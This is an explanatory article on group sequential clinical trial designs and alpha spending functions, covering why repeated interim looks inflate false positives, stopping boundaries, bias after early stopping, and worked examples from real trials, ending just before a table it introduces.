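# Group sequential designs and alpha spending in adaptive trials, with an application to AI evaluation

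## Why repeated looks at the data raise the false positive rate

In a group sequential design, statisticians analyse a clinical trial's results after each new group of patients and may end the trial early if the evidence is strong enough. An analysis before the planned end is called an interim analysis, or a look. An ordinary significance test has a known chance of a false positive, usually 5%, but only if researchers run it once. If they repeat it as the data come in and stop at the first significant result, the chance rises well above 5%. Group sequential designs bring it back down by requiring stronger evidence at each look. Alpha spending, a later refinement, does the same without fixing the exact timing of the looks in advance.

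Group sequential designs and alpha spending both belong to a wider family of adaptive designs. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft international guideline published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), defines these as designs that allow planned changes to a trial based on its own interim data. Outside medicine too, anyone who tests accumulating data and may stop or change course because of the results risks more false positives. For example, a laboratory takes this risk when it extends the safety tests of an AI model after seeing the first scores.

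### A trial with a single test

Suppose researchers test a new blood pressure drug on 400 patients, randomly assigning 200 to the drug and 200 to a placebo. Three months later, they measure how far each patient's blood pressure has fallen. The falls have a standard deviation σ of 10 mmHg (millimetres of mercury) in both arms. Let θ be the true difference between the average fall on the drug and the average fall on the placebo. The null hypothesis is that the drug has no average effect (θ = 0).

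The estimate of θ is the observed difference between the two averages. With n patients per arm, its variance is 2σ²/n, here 2 × 100/200 = 1, so its standard error is 1 mmHg. The z statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error. Under the null hypothesis, z follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

Suppose the drug arm does better by 2.2 mmHg, so that z = 2.2. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. It is 2.8% in a two-sided test, which counts extreme results in either direction, and 1.4% in a one-sided test, which counts only results in the drug's favour. Researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a level they chose beforehand. That level, called the Type I error rate or alpha, is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, which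 in a trial means declaring a useless treatment effective.

A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, so half of its false positives are false findings of harm. Regulators usually ask for significance at the one-sided 2.5% level, as Jennison (2024) explains in *Group Sequential Designs and Sample Size Re-estimation*. Both tests find a benefit when z is above 1.96, and the two figures often describe the same practice.

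Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the treatment does work. If the drug truly lowers blood pressure by 3 mmHg more than the placebo, z centres on 3 instead of 0, and it exceeds 1.96 in about 85% of such trials. For 90% power the researchers need more patients, and the usual way to work out how many goes through a quantity called information, the reciprocal of the estimate's variance:

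I = 1/variance = n/(2σ²), and z = estimate × √I

The required information is (1.96 + 1.28)²/3², or about 1.17, which corresponds to 234 patients per arm. Here 1.28 is the 90th percentile of the standard normal distribution, used for 90% power. The information fraction at a look is the share of the planned total information collected so far. In the blood pressure trial, this is the share of patients measured. In a trial that compares survival, information grows roughly with the number of deaths, so half the patients may provide much less than half the information.

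### Why trials look early, and who looks

Few trial organisers are willing to wait for the last patient before looking at the data. The statistician Peter Armitage, who brought sequential methods into medicine, described the dilemma of when to stop in an interview, *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop* (2013). Stopping too soon leaves an imprecise answer, and ethical objections may then prevent anyone from running another trial, while running too long gives more patients than necessary the worse treatment. Stopping early also saves money. Jennison estimates that a late-stage trial can cost €10,000 to €50,000 per patient, and that the expected size of a group sequential trial is typically 60 to 70% of that of a fixed trial with the same alpha and power. This saving is an average, since a group sequential trial that never stops early has to be somewhat larger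 than the fixed one to keep the same power.

Stopping a trial early can reduce the number of patients it enrols. In a Brazilian trial of mechanical clot removal after stroke, the investigators planned for 690 patients and first analysed the data when 174 had completed 90 days of follow-up. The result crossed the boundary they had set in advance, and they stopped enrolment at 221 (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023, *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*).

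A data monitoring committee usually reviews the data during a trial. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance, describes it as a group with relevant expertise that regularly reviews the accumulating data and advises the sponsor to continue, modify or stop the trial. The sponsor sets up the committee, but it should be independent of the sponsor and of the running of the trial. Often only the committee sees unblinded results, which show which treatment each group received, and it keeps them confidential. It looks for signs of harm, convincing benefit, and futility, the prospect that the trial will fail even if it runs to the end. US rules require such a committee only for certain emergency trials without patients' consent, though the FDA strongly recommends one wherever participants risk death or serious illness. The committee takes the statistical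 boundary into account when giving advice but still uses its own judgement. Armitage, who sat on many of these committees, did not try to apply a strict sequential plan on most of them, because nobody could predict when the analyses would take place.

### How fast the error grows

Suppose now that the blood pressure drug is useless, and that the researchers test at the 5% level halfway through and again at the end, ready to announce a finding whenever z lies outside ±1.96. They make a Type I error if either test rejects. For K looks the overall rate is

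α = Pr(|Z₁| > 1.96 or |Z₂| > 1.96 or … or |Z_K| > 1.96, given θ = 0)

where Z₁ is the z statistic at the first look, Z₂ at the second, and so on. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated such probabilities in a 1969 paper on repeated significance tests, for normal outcomes as well as two other kinds. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, set out the figures for cancer researchers. They appear in the middle column below and assume equally spaced looks, two-sided tests at 5% and a normal outcome with known variance. The right-hand column gives, for comparison, the chance of at least one false positive in the same number of unrelated experiments, 1 − 0.95^K.

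| Number of tests | Repeated looks at one trial | Independent experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 3 | 11% | 14% |
| 4 | 13% | 19% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 50 | 32% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | over 99.9% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% |

Five looks at the data nearly triple the false positive rate, and ten almost quadruple it. The course notes *Sequential methods and trial protocols* report a similar increase in a simulation of 10,000 trials with no treatment effect. Each trial was analysed after every 30 patients up to 300, and 19% reached significance at some point. Pocock adds that results are broadly similar for other types of outcome and other patterns of testing.

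Early in a trial, chance can produce large differences between the arms. Ciolino and colleagues simulated a trial in which patients in both arms had a 30% chance of success. The difference was not significant with 142 patients per arm, but it became significant after one more patient was added to each, with 45 successes against 29 (p = 0.042). At the end of the trial the gap was again 16 successes, but that was now a difference of 4.5 percentage points instead of 11, and the p-value was 0.212. Researchers who stopped at the first significant result would have reported a treatment effect that did not exist.

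### Why the looks are not separate chances

The final analysis of the blood pressure trial includes every patient from the halfway analysis, which is why the middle column grows so much more slowly than the right-hand one. Let Y be the z statistic computed from the second half of the patients alone. Y and Z₁ come from different people, so they are independent. The final estimate is the average of the two half-trial estimates, and this gives

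Z₂ = (Z₁ + Y)/√2

If the first look comes at information fraction t = I₁/I₂ instead of one half, the formula becomes Z₂ = √t × Z₁ + √(1 − t) × Y. The correlation between Z₁ and Z₂ is therefore √t. At the halfway point it is √0.5, or about 0.71.

The general result, which statisticians call the canonical joint distribution, has three parts:

- The statistics Z₁, …, Z_K together follow a multivariate normal distribution.
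- Each Z_k has mean θ√I_k and variance 1.
- For an earlier look j and a later look k, the covariance of Z_j and Z_k is √(I_j/I_k).

Because each variance is 1, the covariance is also the correlation. Jennison derives the result directly for comparisons of normal means and lists wider uses, including models fitted by maximum likelihood in large samples and the standard tests for survival data. Outside the normal case, the result is an approximation, and Lewis (2023) warns in *An introduction to group sequential methods* that it may be much less reliable very early in a trial, when information is low.

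Converting each Z_k to the equivalent score statistic, S_k = Z_k√I_k, makes the calculations manageable. The change in S from one look to the next depends only on the new patients, so successive changes are independent. A computer can then handle the looks one at a time, with a chain of one-dimensional integrals, instead of integrating over all of them at once.

The two-look case is small enough to follow by hand. The final test finds in the drug's favour when (Z₁ + Y)/√2 exceeds 1.96, that is, when Z₁ + Y exceeds 2.77. A trial that stood at exactly 1.96 halfway needs only Y > 0.81 from its second half, and chance alone supplies that 21% of the time. A trial that stood at zero needs Y > 2.77, which happens 0.3% of the time. Averaging over all possible values of Z₁, and counting both directions, gives a probability of 1.69% that both looks are significant. Hence

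α = 5% + 5% − 1.69% = 8.31%

Out of 10,000 trials of useless drugs, all run to the end, about 500 look significant halfway and 500 at the end. About 169 trials look significant both times, so 831 look significant at least once. If the two tests were independent, only 25 trials would look significant both times, and 975 would look significant at least once. Of the 500 false positives at the halfway look, about 331 are no longer significant at the end.

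Lewis splits the false positive rate according to the look at which the error occurs. The first look contributes 5%. The second contributes the probability of rejecting at that look after not rejecting at the first, which is 3.31% here. Stopping boundaries correct the inflation by raising the cut-offs until these contributions add up to the intended alpha.

The correlation rule also explains the bottom row of the table. The correlation depends only on the ratio of information, so it is 0.71 between z at 100 patients and z at 200, and also between z at 100,000 and z at 200,000. This means z tends to change as much with each doubling of the data as it did with the last. A thousand equally spaced looks span only about ten doublings, so the error rate rises slowly, but it never levels off. If a researcher can keep recruiting forever, z is certain to cross ±1.96 eventually.

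### An objection to counting looks

Some statisticians do not accept that the number of looks should affect the conclusion. Reviewing Armitage's book on sequential trials in 1963, Frank Anscombe called sequential analysis "a hoax" and argued that the interpretation of a trial should rest on what the researchers observed, not on what they might have observed. Zhou and Ji (2021), in *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs*, set out the modern version of this view. A Bayesian starts with a prior distribution, which expresses beliefs about the treatment effect before the trial, and updates it with the data. If the updated probability that the drug works is 96%, it stays the same whether the researchers have looked once or fifty times. If the probability is 94% today, its expected value after the next patient is also 94%, so the researchers cannot expect to raise it by continuing the trial.

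The argument is sound on its own terms, but it does not concern the Type I error rate. Zhou and Ji took a rule that stops as soon as the probability of benefit exceeds 95%, with a particular prior and at most 1,000 patients, and calculated how often it approves a drug with no effect. It does so 5% of the time with one look, 13% with five and 39% with a thousand. The reassurance about the 94% holds on average over the effects that the prior allows for, so it is only as reliable as the prior. The Type I error rate needs no prior, and a regulator judging many drugs from optimistic sponsors has good reason to insist on it. A Bayesian design can also control the Type I error rate. The trial of the COVID-19 vaccine BNT162b2, for example, used a Bayesian design with four planned interim analyses, and its designers chose the stopping boundaries to hold the overall Type I error rate at 2.5%.

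### From munitions to groups of patients

Sequential testing began in wartime factories, where Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test was developed for quality control in the United States. After every observation, the inspector computes how many times more probable the data are under the alternative hypothesis than under the null, and stops when this ratio leaves a fixed band. For a Type I error rate of 5% and power of 90%, the inspector rejects the null hypothesis at a ratio of about 18 and accepts it at about 0.1. Armitage worked on similar problems in a British unit that inspected batches of products such as fuses, where he received Wald's report in confidence. He joined the Medical Research Council's statistical unit in London in 1947 and later adapted the idea to clinical trials in a 1954 paper and a 1960 book. Early stopping, which had saved factories money, could also spare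 patients an inferior treatment.

These early medical designs required a test after every patient or pair of patients, which suited small trials under one investigator but fitted cancer research badly. Pocock pointed out that tumour response and survival take months or years to observe, that matching patients in pairs was impractical, and that data from several hospitals arrive late. He knew of no cancer trial that had successfully used a formal sequential design. Informal interim analysis was common, however. In an international survey of 40 trials, 33 had analysed interim results, commonly every four to six months. Of the 38 trials with a response to a question about stopping rules, 22 had no such rule.

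Klim McPherson, Armitage's co-author on the 1969 paper, warned clinicians in a two-page note in 1974 that repeated looks at the data raise the false positive rate. He showed that testing at a significance level of 1.07% at each of ten looks keeps the overall rate at 5%. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit the note's plain tables with carrying the point beyond statisticians. Pocock turned the same reasoning into a general method for analysing data in groups at intervals, as trial organisers were already doing, provided they fix the number of tests before the trial starts.

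## Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming stopping boundaries

A stopping boundary is a list of cut-offs for the z statistic, one for each look. Zhou and Ji note that many such lists hold the false positive rate at exactly 5%. Statisticians therefore first choose a shape, which fixes how the cut-offs at different looks relate to each other. They then find the one constant that makes the total probability of crossing the boundary under the null hypothesis equal to alpha.

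### Solving for the constant

Pocock's boundary, published in 1977, uses the same cut-off c at every look. In the blood pressure trial with one look halfway and one at the end, c = 1.96 gives a false positive rate of 8.31%. Setting c = 2.24 gives each look a 2.5% chance of a false positive, but the overall rate is only 4.3% because some trials cross the cut-off at both looks. With c = 2.178, each look has a 2.94% chance of a false positive and 0.88% of trials cross at both, so the overall rate is 2.94% + 2.94% − 0.88% = 5.00%.

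With more looks, a computer runs the same search. It can calculate the crossing probability by integration or estimate it by simulation, as *Robust Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Generalized Estimating Equations* (2026) does. For Pocock's boundary, the simulation generates many trials of a useless drug and records the largest absolute z that each trial reaches at any look. The constant is the value that only 5% of the trials exceed.

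O'Brien and Fleming proposed a falling boundary in 1979. With K equally spaced looks, the cut-off at look k is

c_k = C × √(K/k)

The cut-off is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of the information, and the trial stops when z√(k/K) passes the constant C. That quantity is proportional to the score statistic, which in the blood pressure trial is proportional to the total fall in the drug arm minus the total fall in the placebo arm. An O'Brien–Fleming trial therefore stops when this difference reaches a fixed amount, regardless of the number of patients so far. For two looks C is 1.978, so the cut-offs are 2.797 halfway and 1.978 at the end. The halfway look contributes about 0.5 percentage points to the error rate and the final look 4.5, compared with 2.9 and 2.1 under Pocock's boundary.

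For five equally spaced looks and a two-sided alpha of 5%, the constants that Zhang, in *Early Stopping of Clinical Trials*, tabulates give these boundaries:

| Look | Pocock z | Pocock p-value | O'Brien–Fleming z | O'Brien–Fleming p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.63 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.28 | 0.023 |
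| 5 | 2.41 | 0.016 | 2.04 | 0.041 |

The Pocock constant rises with the number of looks, from 2.18 for two to 2.56 for ten. Both boundaries also have continuous versions, for researchers who want to check the data after every observation. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) derives them for monitoring that starts at a minimum sample size and ends at a fixed multiple of it.

### Haybittle–Peto and Wang–Tsiatis

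Haybittle (1971) and Peto and colleagues (1976) proposed a simpler rule that sets one very strict cut-off for all the interim looks and leaves the final test almost unchanged. *Group Sequential Clinical Trial Designs for Normally Distributed Outcome Variables* (Grayling, Wason and Mander, 2017) uses z = 3 at the interim looks and solves for the final cut-off, which is slightly above 1.96. Another version requires p < 0.001 (z = 3.29) at the interim looks.

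Some researchers keep 1.96 as the final critical value instead of adjusting it for the interim looks, which raises the error rate above 5%. Under the null hypothesis, the probability of a z beyond ±3 is 0.27% at each look, so four interim looks can add at most 1.1 percentage points. *Balancing Evidentiary Value and Sample Size of Adaptive Designs* (2025), a study of designs for animal experiments, keeps the fixed design's sample of 50 in a four-look Haybittle–Peto design and accepts a slightly higher Type I error rate in return for slightly higher power.

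Wang and Tsiatis joined the Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming shapes in a single family in 1987:

c_k = C × (k/K)^(Δ − 0.5)

Setting Δ = 0.5 makes the exponent zero and gives Pocock's flat boundary, while Δ = 0 gives the O'Brien–Fleming boundary. Values in between give intermediate slopes. For example, with five looks and Δ = 0.2, the cut-offs are 3.42, 2.78, 2.46, 2.25 and 2.11. Each value of Δ requires a separate search for C.

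### What each boundary costs

Because the final cut-off is above 1.96, a group sequential trial needs a larger maximum sample size than a fixed one. Zhang gives the required increase for five looks, a two-sided alpha of 5% and 90% power, and also the average size if the treatment works as well as the planners assumed. Applied to the blood pressure trial, where a fixed design needs 234 patients per arm, the multipliers give:

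| Design | Maximum per arm | Average per arm if the drug works | Final cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, one test | 234 | 234 | 1.96 |
| Pocock | 283 (× 1.21) | 159 (× 0.68) | 2.41 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 241 (× 1.03) | 176 (× 0.75) | 2.04 |

When the drug works, a trial with Pocock's boundary needs fewer patients on average than one with O'Brien–Fleming's because it can stop early more easily. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* calculates the chances of stopping early for three-look designs with the same power. If the drug works as assumed, a Pocock trial has a 39% chance of stopping at the first look, compared with 6% for O'Brien–Fleming. The chances of stopping by the second look are 73% and 59%.

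If the drug has no effect, almost every trial runs to its maximum size, so the larger maximum only adds patients. The same three-look designs then use an average of 14% more patients than a fixed trial under Pocock and 1% more under O'Brien–Fleming. *Optimal scheduling of interim analyses in group sequential trials* (He, Cro and Billot, 2025) reports that Pocock's design also tends to need more patients when the drug works but less well than hoped.

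For five looks, the member of the Wang–Tsiatis family with the smallest average size when the drug works has Δ = 0.45, close to Pocock. Most trialists still prefer something like O'Brien–Fleming, and Zhang gives several reasons. Most trials have historically failed to show a difference, so the average size under the null hypothesis matters too. Early data are often less reliable, and the first patients may not be typical. A five-look Pocock design also has the awkward property of counting a final p-value of 0.03 as not significant. At the fifth look, the z of 2.2 from the single-test blood pressure trial would pass the O'Brien–Fleming cut-off but not Pocock's.

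The Haybittle–Peto rule barely raises a trial's maximum size, but it reduces the average size by less. The ADRENAL trial, which compared the steroid hydrocortisone with a placebo in patients with septic shock, used this rule with two interim looks. According to calculations by He and colleagues, if the drug had cut deaths from 33% to 28%, as the investigators hoped, the trial would have had a 37% chance of stopping early and an average size of about 3,005 patients, out of a maximum of 3,589. *Adaptive designs in critical care trials* (Li, Cornelius and colleagues, 2023) simulated 10,000 trials based on ADRENAL and another large critical care trial, and found that the rule reduced the average size by less than 1% when the drug had no effect.

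### One trial under three rules

Suppose the blood pressure researchers measure 50 more patients per arm before each look, up to 250 per arm. The standard error of the difference at look k is then 2/√k mmHg. The results below are invented.

| Look | Patients per arm | Difference so far (mmHg) | z | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 3.6 | 1.80 | Continue | Continue |
| 2 | 100 | 3.5 | 2.47 | Stop | Continue |
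| 3 | 150 | 2.9 | 2.51 | – | Continue |
| 4 | 200 | 2.7 | 2.70 | – | Stop |
| 5 | 250 | 2.6 | 2.91 | – | – |

Under Pocock's boundary, the trial stops after 100 patients per arm, with an estimated benefit of 3.5 mmHg. Under O'Brien–Fleming, it stops after 200 per arm, with an estimate of 2.7 mmHg. Under Haybittle–Peto, no interim z reaches 3, so the trial runs to the end, where the final z of 2.91 is clearly significant. All three rules lead to the conclusion that the drug works, but the trial stops at different times and gives different estimates of the benefit.

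The cut-offs look stricter when converted into differences in blood pressure. The planners expected the drug to beat the placebo by 3 mmHg, but to stop the trial at the first look, it would have to do so by 4.8 mmHg under Pocock and 9.1 mmHg under O'Brien–Fleming. By the fifth look, the required difference is 2.2 mmHg under Pocock and 1.8 mmHg under O'Brien–Fleming.

### The HOVON87 myeloma trial

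Researchers have applied the boundaries to data from a real trial, HOVON87/NMSG18, which compared lenalidomide with thalidomide, each added to standard treatment for newly diagnosed multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The main outcome was progression-free survival, the time until the disease worsened or the patient died. The original design called for 668 patients and 377 events, with no formal rule for stopping early. The final hazard ratio was 0.87, meaning the event rate was about 13% lower on lenalidomide, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.04, p = 0.12).

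In *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials*, Seefat, van der Maas and colleagues (2025) asked what would have happened with interim looks at 33% and 67% of the planned events. They used alpha-spending versions of the Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming boundaries, and a "gamma" version between them. Each design allowed the trial to stop for efficacy if the hazard ratio was low enough, or for futility if it was too high.

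| Design | Patients | Events | Look 1: stop below / above | Look 1: observed | Look 2: stop below / above | Look 2: observed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 668 | 377 | – | – | – | – | Not significant at the end |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 702 | 393 | 0.52 / 1.13 | 0.73 | 0.73 / 0.88 | 0.87 | Not significant at the end |
| Gamma | 720 | 407 | 0.63 / 1.04 | 0.74 | 0.75 / 0.89 | 0.86 | Not significant at the end |
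| Pocock | 838 | 503 | 0.70 / 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.78 / 0.85 | 0.88 | Stopped for futility at look 2 |

Only the Pocock design would have stopped early, and the benefit would have been modest. Its second look came after 335 events, 42 fewer than the original design needed in total, and the plan called for 170 more patients. Recruitment had already finished by then, so stopping would have shortened the follow-up without sparing anyone the treatment. The O'Brien–Fleming design came within about 0.01 of its futility limit at the second look, so the different decisions in this one trial are weak evidence of which design would do better in others.

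The Pocock design's event total is 33% above the original, far more than the 15% Zhang gives for a three-look Pocock boundary without futility stopping. Allowing a trial to stop for futility makes it more likely to miss a treatment that works, so planners need extra patients or events to make up for the lost power. He and colleagues found that adding a futility boundary raised the maximum size by up to 29% for Pocock designs and 15% for O'Brien–Fleming designs.

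### Why early stopping exaggerates the effect

A trial stops early for benefit only if its estimated effect is high at that moment. Sometimes the treatment really is that good, but often chance has raised the estimate, and stopping means that no data from later patients can correct it. In the invented trial, for example, the estimate was 3.5 mmHg at the Pocock stop and 2.6 mmHg once all the patients had been measured.

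*Sequential methods and trial protocols* uses simulation to measure how much early stopping exaggerates the estimated effect. The true effect was 0.35 standard deviations, and each trial had up to ten looks under a Pocock boundary, with 15 new patients per arm at each look. Stopping at the first look required an observed effect of at least 0.93, about 2.7 times the true effect. By the tenth look, 0.30 was enough. The average estimate was 0.53 in trials that reached significance, 0.23 in those that never did, and 0.45 over all trials.

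How much this bias matters in practice is disputed. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues, 2023) cites several authors who consider it minimal, and one group who found that leaving early-stopped trials out of a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many trials, does more harm than including them. The score statistic helps to explain this. Whatever the stopping rule, its expected value when the trial stops equals the true effect times the expected information. An average that weights trials by their information therefore approaches the true effect over many trials run under the same rule, because the exaggerated early results come from small trials and carry little weight. This doesn't help someone reading a single trial that stopped early, because there are no other results to offset the exaggeration.

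Stopping early also biases the estimated effects on outcomes correlated with the main one, and it leaves less data on harms. Robertson and colleagues describe a trial of vitamin E in premature babies that stopped with about half its planned participants, after an analysis showed less bleeding in the skull. A later review of the evidence found that vitamin E increases the risk of sepsis, an effect the shortened trial did not detect.

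Statisticians can correct the estimate in several ways:

- **Bias-adjusted estimate.** The analyst calculates how far the ordinary estimate would be off, on average, for each possible true effect. The corrected value is the effect for which the average ordinary estimate equals the one observed.
- **Median-unbiased estimate.** This is the effect at which the trial would have had a 50% chance of a result at least as strong as the one observed, counting an earlier stop for benefit as stronger than a later one. For the invented trial under Pocock's boundary it is about 3.4 mmHg, slightly below the ordinary estimate of 3.5.
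- **Mean-unbiased estimate.** Every trial has a first look, so the first-look estimate is free of stopping bias. The analyst averages it over all the paths the data could have taken to the final result.

No estimate is best in every respect. The mean-unbiased estimate has no bias when averaged over all possible trials, but the review *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* reports that it tends to have a larger mean squared error than the ordinary or bias-adjusted estimates. If a trial stops at the first look, it is the same as the ordinary estimate, because there is only one path to average over. This is consistent with *Point estimation following a two-stage group sequential trial* (Grayling and Wason, 2022), which compared nine estimators and found that this one often has a large bias among trials that stopped at a particular stage. Corrected estimates remain rare in published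 trials. Robertson and colleagues advise researchers to choose one in the statistical analysis plan, before they see any results, and to prefer an unbiased or less biased estimate wherever one exists.

### What researchers must fix in advance

Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming each calculated their constants for a fixed number of equally spaced looks, so researchers must settle both the number and the spacing before the trial starts. The Pocock cut-off is 2.18 for a trial planned with two looks and 2.29 for one planned with three. If researchers plan two looks and decide after the first to add a third, they have already tested once at 2.18, and keeping that cut-off for the remaining looks raises the error rate above 5%.

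The timing of the analyses determines how strongly the z values are correlated. Suppose the two-look blood pressure trial holds its first analysis after 10% of the patients instead of half, and still uses 2.18. The two tests then share fewer patients, and the false positive rate rises to roughly 5.7%. Researchers can space the analyses unequally if they choose the spacing beforehand and solve for the constant again.

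Choosing the timing of the looks can also make a trial more efficient. HYPRESS, a trial of hydrocortisone to prevent septic shock, used an O'Brien–Fleming design with looks at one third and two thirds of its patients. If the drug had worked as hoped, the trial would have had only a 1.9% chance of stopping at the first look. Moving the looks to 57% and 76% raises this to 27.6%, according to calculations by He and colleagues. The average size falls from 263 patients to 253, and the maximum rises from 308 to 310. They also calculate that, beyond three interim analyses, each further one reduces the average size by at most 1.8%. Such a schedule works only if the analyses happen when planned, but monitoring committees usually meet on calendar dates. Alpha spending removes the need to predict how many results will have arrived by each meeting.

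## Alpha spending functions and flexible timing of looks

The timing problem arose in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial (BHAT), which compared deaths among 3,837 heart attack patients who took either propranolol or a placebo. Its monitoring committee used an O'Brien–Fleming boundary with seven looks. At the sixth look, the z statistic was 2.82, above the cut-off of 2.23, and the trial stopped almost a year early. Critics then pointed out that the committee had met on calendar dates, while the boundary assumed an equal number of deaths between meetings. The boundary also gave no cut-off for an extra meeting between scheduled looks. In *Interim Analysis*, DeMets and Lan (1994) describe how this experience led them to develop alpha spending.

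### Spending the error rate over time

Lan and DeMets (1983) set out the method in *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials*. Before the trial, researchers choose a spending function α\*(t). It starts at 0 when the information fraction t is 0, never falls, and reaches alpha when t is 1. Its value at t is the total probability of a false positive that the trial may use by that point. A year earlier, Slud and Wei had proposed dividing alpha among a fixed number of looks. Lan and DeMets instead tied the alpha spent to the information fraction, so researchers can look at the data at any time.

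Statisticians calculate each cut-off only when its look takes place. For a one-sided test, the cut-offs c₁, c₂, … solve these equations under the null hypothesis:

Pr(Z₁ ≥ c₁) = α\*(t₁)

Pr(Z₁ < c₁, …, Z_{k−1} < c_{k−1} and Z_k ≥ c_k) = α\*(t_k) − α\*(t_{k−1})

A two-sided test uses |Z| in place of Z. The first cut-off comes from the normal distribution. For each later look, a computer holds the earlier cut-offs fixed and searches for the c_k that makes the chance of a first crossing at that look equal to the newly available alpha. At t = 1, the amounts from all the looks add up to the total alpha.

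For example, suppose researchers spend a one-sided alpha of 0.025 in proportion to information, so that α\*(t) = 0.025t. If the first look comes at 20% of the information, they may spend 0.005, and the cut-off is 2.576. If the second comes at 50%, total spending rises to 0.0125, which leaves 0.0075 for this look and gives a cut-off of 2.377. The final cut-off is 2.141. Proschan, Lan and Wittes (2006), who work through this example in *Statistical Monitoring of Clinical Trials*, compare it with two other functions at the same looks:

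| Information fraction | O'Brien–Fleming-type | Linear | Pocock-type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4.877 | 2.576 | 2.438 |
| 0.50 | 2.963 | 2.377 | 2.333 |
| 1.00 | 1.969 | 2.141 | 2.225 |

The equations do not include future looks, so the researchers do not need to know when they will happen or how many there will be. The calculation uses the correlation between looks, √(I_j/I_k), which depends only on information already collected.

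The search is simplest when new data are independent of old data. That independence fails in some trials that measure the same people repeatedly. Li and Cook (2025) give an example in *Group sequential analysis of marked point processes*, where frequent plasma donors tend to join a trial early and keep supplying results. Statisticians can still use a spending function in such trials, but they must work out the full joint distribution of the test statistics.

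### The main spending functions

In the formulas below, Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and z_p is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. For example, z_0.025 is 1.96.

| Function | Formula for α\*(t) | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien–Fleming-type | 2[1 − Φ(z_{α/2}/√t)] | One-sided tests |
| O'Brien–Fleming-type | 4[1 − Φ(z_{α/4}/√t)] | Two-sided tests |
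| Pocock-type | α ln[1 + (e − 1)t] | Either, with α the total for that test |
| Power family | αt^ρ, with ρ > 0 | Either |
| Hwang–Shih–DeCani family | α(1 − e^{−γt})/(1 − e^{−γ}), with γ ≠ 0 | Either |

The O'Brien–Fleming-type function comes from applying the O'Brien–Fleming rule to a trial monitored continuously. The rule stops the trial when B(t) = z√t reaches a constant b. Under the null hypothesis, once B(t) has reached b, it is equally likely to be above or below b at any later time. The probability of reaching b by time t is therefore twice the probability that B(t) is above b, or 2[1 − Φ(b/√t)]. Setting this equal to alpha at t = 1 gives b = z_{α/2}.

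The two-sided version gives half of alpha to each direction, as Xu, Mütze and colleagues (2024) set out in *A studentized permutation test in group sequential designs*. Halfway through a trial with a two-sided alpha of 0.05, the two-sided formula spends 0.0031. Putting 0.05 into the one-sided formula gives 0.0056, nearly twice as much. Some published versions also print z_α where z_{α/2} belongs. Setting t = 1 exposes this error, because the correct formula then returns alpha.

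Pocock's boundary has no such continuous version. A cut-off that is the same at every look would have to rise indefinitely as the number of looks grew, and in the limit the trial would spend all its alpha at the start. Lan and DeMets therefore chose a logarithmic curve that closely matches Pocock's cut-offs for a moderate number of looks. With five equally spaced looks and a one-sided alpha of 0.025, it gives cut-offs between 2.44 and 2.39, compared with Pocock's constant 2.41. The O'Brien–Fleming-type function is also an approximation. For the same five looks, its cut-offs run from 4.90 to 2.03, while the original boundary runs from 4.56 to 2.04.

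The power and Hwang–Shih–DeCani families each have a parameter that controls how early the trial spends its alpha. A power of 1 spends it evenly, and higher powers save more for the end. In the Hwang–Shih–DeCani family, negative values of γ save alpha for later and positive values spend it early, while values close to 0 give nearly even spending. For a two-sided alpha of 0.05, the functions spend these totals:

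| Function | By 25% | By 50% | By 75% | By 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien–Fleming-type | 0.00001 | 0.0031 | 0.0193 | 0.05 |
| Hwang–Shih–DeCani, γ = −4 | 0.0016 | 0.0060 | 0.0178 | 0.05 |
| Power, ρ = 3 | 0.0008 | 0.0063 | 0.0211 | 0.05 |
| Power, ρ = 1 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | 0.0375 | 0.05 |
| Pocock-type | 0.0179 | 0.0310 | 0.0414 | 0.05 |

### Moving a look or adding one

HELP-GC, a South Korean trial, tests whether eradicating the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* prevents new tumours in patients who have had part of their stomach removed for early cancer. Its protocol, *Effect of Helicobacter pylori eradication on remnant stomach neoplasms after curative gastrectomy* (Ko, Noh and colleagues, 2025), specifies 984 patients and one interim look, after 33 of an expected 66 tumours. The trial uses the O'Brien–Fleming-type spending function with a two-sided alpha of 0.05. The planned nominal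 levels, which the p-value must fall below for a significant result, are 0.003 at the interim look and 0.049 at the final analysis.

The formula reproduces both figures. At t = 0.5, it gives 4[1 − Φ(2.241/0.707)] = 0.0031, which corresponds to a cut-off of 2.96. The final analysis may then add 0.0469 to the error rate, and solving the second equation gives a cut-off of 1.97, or a nominal level of 0.049. The two levels add up to slightly more than 0.05 because some trials would cross both cut-offs.

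The protocol bases alpha spending on the actual number of tumours at each look. The table shows what happens if the interim look comes early or late, or if the committee adds a second one. The final analysis takes place at 66 tumours in every case.

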